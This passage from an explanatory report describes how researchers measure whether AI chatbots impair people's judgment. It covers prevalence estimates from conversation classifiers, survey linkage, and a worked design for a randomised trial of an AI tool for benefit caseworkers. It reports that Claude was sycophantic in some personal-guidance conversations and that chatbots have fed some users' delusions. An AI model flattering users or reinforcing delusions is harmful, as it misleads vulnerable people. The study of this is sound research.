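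An easier check is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations, with the users' consent, and count how many were flagged correctly. Missed cases are much harder to find. If a classifier misses 76 severe conversations in a million, a person would have to read about 13,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, on average, to find one.

Researchers can also focus on subjects where the problem is more common. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle have moderate or severe potential for it. If the problem itself were that common, almost 99 per cent of the hypothetical classifier's flags would be correct. But its specificity would probably be lower for these conversations, because they include more borderline cases than requests to fix code do.

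### What other monitoring measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress or emotional reliance. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that it can detect more real cases, and it warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
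| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these rates come to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some of these people will have been flagged by mistake, which is more likely the more messages a person sends. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and people sent 100 messages a week (both figures are invented), it would wrongly flag about 0.1 per cent of users each week, more than the 0.07 per cent counted as showing signs of psychosis or mania.

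OpenAI's 0.07 per cent and Anthropic's 0.076 per cent are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure is a share of users and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. If each person had ten conversations a week, and no one had more than one severe conversation, 0.076 per cent of conversations would involve 0.76 per cent of people. The two companies also measured different things. OpenAI counted signs of distress in users, some of whom were surely ill before they used ChatGPT, while Anthropic's scale for beliefs mainly rates how the AI responded.

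OpenAI separately assesses ChatGPT's responses and estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced those that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the subject. Clinicians judging whether responses were desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so any measured improvement depends partly on whose standard the company adopts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations but contained no new estimates of how common these problems are.

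Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy directly. It examined a random sample of 1 million conversations and found that about 6 per cent sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The figure was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. Developers can use such figures to see where to improve a model, but the figures can't show whether users believed the flattery or decided differently because of it.

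### Linking conversations to people's lives

Developers can link conversations to what users report about themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and linked the survey answers to those users' records. Only about 400 respondents had written mostly in English, which the classifiers required. Among them, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness or dependence, so the classifiers' ratings corresponded to something users reported.

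Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users' emotional language changed little, while a few users' increased or decreased. The records don't show why, because a user who becomes more emotional may be responding to the chatbot or to something else in their life, such as a divorce. In a 28-day trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed, the heaviest users became more dependent and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused these changes.

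None of this measured whether people decided well. A similar survey could do so by asking users, a few weeks after a conversation, whether they followed the advice and whether they would follow it again. It would also have to include people whose conversations the classifier had not flagged. Suppose 20 per cent of people with flagged conversations regret what they did, compared with 15 per cent of people who discussed similar problems in unflagged ones. Surveying only the first group would make the harm look like 20 points instead of 5. Even the 5-point difference might arise because people with harder problems have more flagged conversations.

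Independent researchers have access to much less data. The largest public collection of natural chatbot conversations is WildChat. It contains 1,039,785 ChatGPT transcripts from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). The models that produced them are now long out of date. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cautions that WildChat may overrepresent certain kinds of users and uses. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), general collections also miss the subjects and emotional dynamics of the long conversations that vulnerable people have.

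Some researchers therefore ask the people affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed usable records from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm, and raters judged that 102 of them involved delusions. Donated records can cover months of someone's life, and reports can include what happened after the person closed the chat, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't see. But people come forward because something went wrong, so neither study can be used to estimate how often chatbot use leads to delusions. The first study also excluded records that showed no evidence of delusions.

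With access to developers' data, independent researchers could combine these advantages. They could apply the same classifier to random samples of conversations from several companies, which would make the rates comparable, and, with users' consent, have people check a sample of the flagged conversations. Companies could allow this on their own secure computers, without releasing private conversations.

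## How to design a study that tests for impairment

Researchers can use records of real conversations to identify where people's judgment may be at risk. But to find out whether a feature of an AI system makes decisions worse, they have to change that feature, keep everything else the same and compare the decisions people make.

Suppose a state agency gives its caseworkers an AI tool that summarises each claim for food benefits and recommends approving or refusing it. The tool doesn't show which documents or rules its statements come from, and the agency wants to know whether this impairs caseworkers' judgment. This example and its figures are invented, but US states increasingly use AI to run such programmes and reduce caseloads, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

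The closest real study is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits, and asked each of them 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 without a chatbot got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question and averaged 70 per cent. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent. Even the caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time got only 76 per cent, because they often didn't follow its correct suggestions.

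### What to settle in advance

The research team should write down these choices, and preferably publish them, before it collects any data:

- *Decision*: whether to approve or refuse a past claim, given the claimant's documents and the policy manual.
- *Payoffs*: one point for a right decision and none for a wrong one. If the agency thinks that refusing an eligible family is worse than paying an ineligible one, it should give that mistake more weight.
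- *Condition*: the tool doesn't show its sources.
- *Benchmark*: the same tool with its sources shown.
- *Smallest loss that counts*: 5 right decisions in every 100. In an office that decides 1,000 claims a week, this would mean 50 more mistakes a week.

The weight given to each kind of mistake can reverse a result, as it did with the two weather apps. A team that chose the payoffs after seeing the data could therefore pick the ones that gave the answer it wanted.

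The team also needs to know the right decision for every claim. Gosciak and colleagues had two experts confirm each answer, both of whom had worked as quality auditors for the programme. User complaints would be a poor substitute. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* found that in 79 per cent of AI failures in a sample of 100,000 conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

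### Which groups to compare

The team randomly assigns caseworkers to three groups, or arms. One works without the tool, one uses it as deployed, and one uses a version that removes the condition by showing the passage each statement relies on. In this example, the groups get 62, 70 and 75 per cent of claims right, respectively.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tool as deployed and no tool | The effect of the whole tool | 8 points better |
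| Tool as deployed and tool with sources | The effect of leaving out the sources | 5 points worse |
| Tool with sources and no tool | What the improved tool would be worth | 13 points better |

With only the first two arms, the team would find that the tool helps but miss the impairment. The last two alone would show the impairment, but the agency might wrongly conclude that it should scrap the tool. The team doesn't need a fourth arm for the AI alone, because it can score the AI's recommendations directly.

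Participants in the "no tool" condition should have whatever resources caseworkers would otherwise use. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other outside help, which makes the comparison clean. But caseworkers in an office can look things up, so the chatbot may give them a smaller advantage.

The arm with sources also gives people more to read than the deployed tool does, so the team should record how long people spend on each claim. If the sources slow people down and the office can't spare the extra time, both groups should have the same time limit.

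The agency should randomise caseworkers rather than claims. Giving every caseworker the tool on a random half of her claims would require fewer people, because each person would serve as her own comparison, but using the tool on one claim can change how she handles the next. Suppose that using it on every claim gradually makes her careless and lowers her performance by 6 points. If she uses it on only half, her performance might fall by 3 points, perhaps on her unaided claims too, and the study would underestimate the harm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show mathematically that this design gives biased results if people come to overrely on a tool, tire of its alerts or learn when to trust it. Raji (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, also warns that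 an experiment's design can change how people decide and so change the effect it measures.

### How many people it takes

The team wants to be able to detect a fall from 75 to 70 per cent. By convention, it accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. This chance is called the study's *power*. The number of independent decisions needed in each arm is approximately

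(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05²

or about 1,250. The first two numbers come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many decisions.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some caseworkers are better than others. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in results that comes from such lasting differences between people. If it is 0.1 and each person makes 20 decisions, the team has to multiply the number of decisions by

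1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The study needs 3,625 decisions per arm. At 20 decisions per person, that is about 181 people per arm, or 543 across the three arms. Asking each person for 40 decisions would reduce the number per arm only to about 153, and no number of decisions per person could bring it below 125.

Few studies of professionals are this large. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, the comparison between caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots and those without a chatbot had a standard error of 2.9 points. That was precise enough to detect the 8-point gain they found, but the experiment would have missed a true difference of 5 points more than half the time.

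If the agency has only 150 caseworkers, it could drop the arm without the tool and put 75 people in each of the other two. It could then reliably detect only a fall of about 8 points or more. Recruiting from other agencies would be better, as long as they use the same tool and rules.

### How often the AI should be wrong

If the tool's recommendation is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, a caseworker who judges 20 claims will see only about one error, which makes it hard to study how she responds to wrong recommendations. Many experimenters therefore make the AI wrong much more often. It was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in the film-quiz experiments.

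This changes what a study measures. In the example, caseworkers using the deployed tool decide correctly on 72 per cent of claims when its recommendation is right and 32 per cent when it is wrong. With sources, they decide correctly on 76 and 56 per cent, respectively. Without the tool, they decide correctly on 62 per cent of either kind of claim.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Tool as deployed | Tool with sources | Deployed tool compared with no tool | Loss from missing sources |
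|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 75% | 8 points better | 5 points |
| 25% | 62% | 71% | No difference | 9 points |
| 50% | 52% | 66% | 10 points worse | 14 points |
| 100% | 32% | 56% | 30 points worse | 24 points |

The same people with the same tool seem to gain 8 points or lose 10, depending on how many of the recommendations the experimenter makes wrong. At the real error rate, wrong recommendations account for only 1.2 points of the loss from missing sources (5 per cent of 24). The other 3.8 points come from correct recommendations that caseworkers would have followed if they could have checked them. An experiment that used only wrong recommendations would therefore miss most of the loss.

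A better method is to *oversample* the AI's mistakes and then *reweight* the results. Each caseworker sees, say, 5 wrong recommendations among her 20 claims. The team calculates accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, then weights each figure by how often that kind of recommendation occurs in real use. For the deployed tool, this gives 0.95 × 72 + 0.05 × 32, or 70 per cent. With one wrong recommendation per person, the study could reliably detect only a drop of about 15 points in how often people catch them. With five, it could detect a drop of about 8 points. However, the overall result becomes slightly less precise, so the team needs about 193 people per arm instead of 181.

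Reweighting works only if people respond to each recommendation in the same way whether 5 or 25 per cent are wrong. Gosciak and colleagues' results offer some support for this assumption. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with its suggestions about as often whether the chatbot was good or bad. But they completed only one session, and most levels of accuracy had few caseworkers. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who knew how accurate their AI was, did adjust how carefully they worked.

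The team can test the assumption by giving a random subset of participants in each AI arm the real error rate. It can also separately analyze each person's response to the first wrong recommendation she sees, before she can learn from other errors. Neither check reproduces the situation of a caseworker who sees a mistake after three weeks of good recommendations and may have stopped looking for mistakes by then.

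The planted mistakes should be ones the tool really makes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate if it made errors on tasks described as easy. Obvious mistakes could therefore make participants distrust the tool more than they would at work.

An AI tends to make mistakes on harder claims, so comparing claims where its recommendation was right with claims where it was wrong would confuse the effect of the advice with the effect of difficulty. Gosciak and colleagues could obtain plausible wrong suggestions for only 35 of their 89 questions, and these were harder than average, so they compared people on the same 35 questions. Caseworkers got 38 per cent right without a suggestion, 73 per cent with a right one and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one. On easy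 questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75 to 30 per cent, but only four of the questions were easy. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question, so a typical mistake might reduce accuracy less.

The tool may be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of 459 questions about food benefits, the best model answered 76.93 per cent correctly. Recommending a decision on a complete claim may be easier than answering such questions, so the agency should measure the tool's error rate on its own past claims. If the tool were wrong 23 per cent of the time and caseworkers responded to it as before, they would decide about 63 per cent of claims correctly, hardly better than without it.

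### What else can go wrong

Participants have less reason to be careful than they would at work, because no family loses its benefits if they make a mistake. Allred and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on false information, which often lacks real-world context and consequences. Signs of low effort include very quick answers and failed attention checks. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, 37 per cent of participants failed a demanding check. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Leaving them out gave similar results. The agency could also pay a random half of participants for right answers. If payment changes how much worse participants do when sources are missing, the result from the unpaid half may not apply at work.

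The team could recruit 543 people online much more easily than 543 caseworkers. The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants on average, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. But people who know little about the rules get few answers right unaided, so bad advice can't lower their scores much. Wrong suggestions lowered the scores of Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers by 9 percentage points on hard questions, where they got only 22 per cent right by themselves, compared with 45 points on easy ones. A study of novices could therefore underestimate the harm to experts and overestimate the benefit. The team can check for this by comparing the novices' unaided scores with those of a small group of caseworkers.

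Participants may also suspect that the researchers have planted mistakes, and so might reject far more recommendations, including correct ones, after the first obvious error. At the end, the team should ask participants what they thought the study was about before revealing its purpose. Asking earlier could create the suspicion.

People may use a new tool differently once they get used to it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for benefit caseworkers. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

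Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Suppose that in week 8, caseworkers who have just started using the tool are 12 points ahead of those who have never had it, while those who have used it since week 1 are only 8 points ahead. The *immediate effect* is then 12 points, and the *habituation effect* of repeated use is −4 points. This negative habituation effect could mean that people have become careless or have started ignoring the tool, so the team would need to look at their decisions on right and wrong recommendations, or interview them. The design also serves as a withdrawal test for people who stop using the tool in week 8. But it leaves fewer people for the main comparison, so it suits a large agency better than a small one.

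By the time a study appears, the developer may have replaced the model. The agency should use one version throughout the study and save every summary and recommendation the model produces. Researchers can then run the same claims through the new model and see how its mistakes differ. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* did something similar by replacing the AI's replies in conversations from 2024 with replies from three newer models. Failures became much less common, but most of those that remained were still invisible. Reweighting can adjust an old result for a lower error rate, but not for mistakes that have become more convincing.

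If the team tests ten independent outcomes and none has changed, it still has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference. It should therefore name one main outcome in advance and treat the others as leads for later studies. The same applies to subgroups. Chen, Esposito and colleagues write in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that such tools can improve accuracy particularly for newer staff. Gosciak and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found that years of experience were only weakly related to improvement. An agency that wanted to give the tool only to new staff would need a study large enough to test whether they benefit more than experienced staff.

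Simulated caseworkers, played by an LLM, can help the team find confusing instructions before the study starts. They can't replace the participants, because even 100,000 simulated decisions would give a precise estimate only of the LLM's behaviour. If the team wants to use simulations to choose between designs, it should first check that they produce the same ranking as real caseworkers for some versions of the tool that have been tested with both.

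### Consent and debriefing

The study misleads some participants by showing them recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong, so an ethics committee should review it first. For example, an internal review board chaired by independent academics oversaw Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation experiments.

Before agreeing to take part, caseworkers should learn that the tool can make mistakes and that they will hear the full purpose of the study at the end. This is true and doesn't reveal which recommendations are wrong. The warning may make them more careful than usual, but it should do so in both AI arms. They also need to be free to refuse, which is difficult if their employer runs the study, so the agency should not learn who took part or see individual scores.

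Debriefing has to correct the mistakes as well as disclose them. A caseworker who picks up a wrong rule about medical expenses during the study might refuse a real claim the next day. She should get a list of the wrong recommendations she saw, with the right decision and the rule behind each. This may not be enough, because, as Allred and colleagues note, false information can keep influencing judgments after a correction. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants a video and written explanation, then required them to complete a comprehension quiz. The agency could use a similar quiz to check that caseworkers know the correct rules. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data.

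Using past claims, with names removed, protects the claimants. A trial on live claims would put families at risk who had not agreed to take part, so the team should never plant mistakes in one. The team could still use a live trial to compare the tool with and without sources, as long as a second caseworker checked refusals and the team had agreed in advance when to stop if one version was clearly doing harm.

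### Reaching a verdict

With the planned sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the measured loss. If the whole interval is above zero, the team concludes that missing sources impair judgment. If the whole interval is below 5 points, the team concludes that there is no impairment large enough to matter. Otherwise, the study is inconclusive.

The team therefore cannot conclude "no impairment" just because it fails to find a loss. With only 20 people per arm, the interval would extend more than 10 points either side, so a measured loss of zero would still be compatible with a serious loss. The planned sample gives the team about an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 5-point loss if the sources make no difference.

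Any conclusion applies only to the tested version of the tool, the kinds of claims tested, and caseworkers like those in the study. The results below are invented. A negative loss means people did better without the sources.

| Loss from missing sources (95% interval) | Other result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points (5.5 to 12.5) | Deployed tool beats no tool | Missing sources impair judgment by more than the smallest loss that counts. The agency should add them and keep the tool. |
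| 5 points (1.5 to 8.5) | Deployed tool beats no tool | Missing sources impair judgment, but the true loss may be too small to count. |
| 2 points (−1.5 to 5.5) | – | Inconclusive. A larger study is needed. |
| 0 points (−3.5 to 3.5) | Deployed tool beats no tool | No impairment of a size that counts. |
| 0 points (−3.5 to 3.5) | Deployed tool does clearly worse than no tool | The tool impairs judgment, but missing sources are not the main reason. |
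| 1 point (−2.5 to 4.5) | Without sources, people catch 20 points fewer of the wrong recommendations | No overall impairment of a size that counts, but more overreliance. The agency should test again if the tool's mistakes become more common or more serious. |
| −5 points (−8.5 to −1.5) | – | No impairment from missing sources. Showing them makes decisions worse, possibly because there is more to read. |
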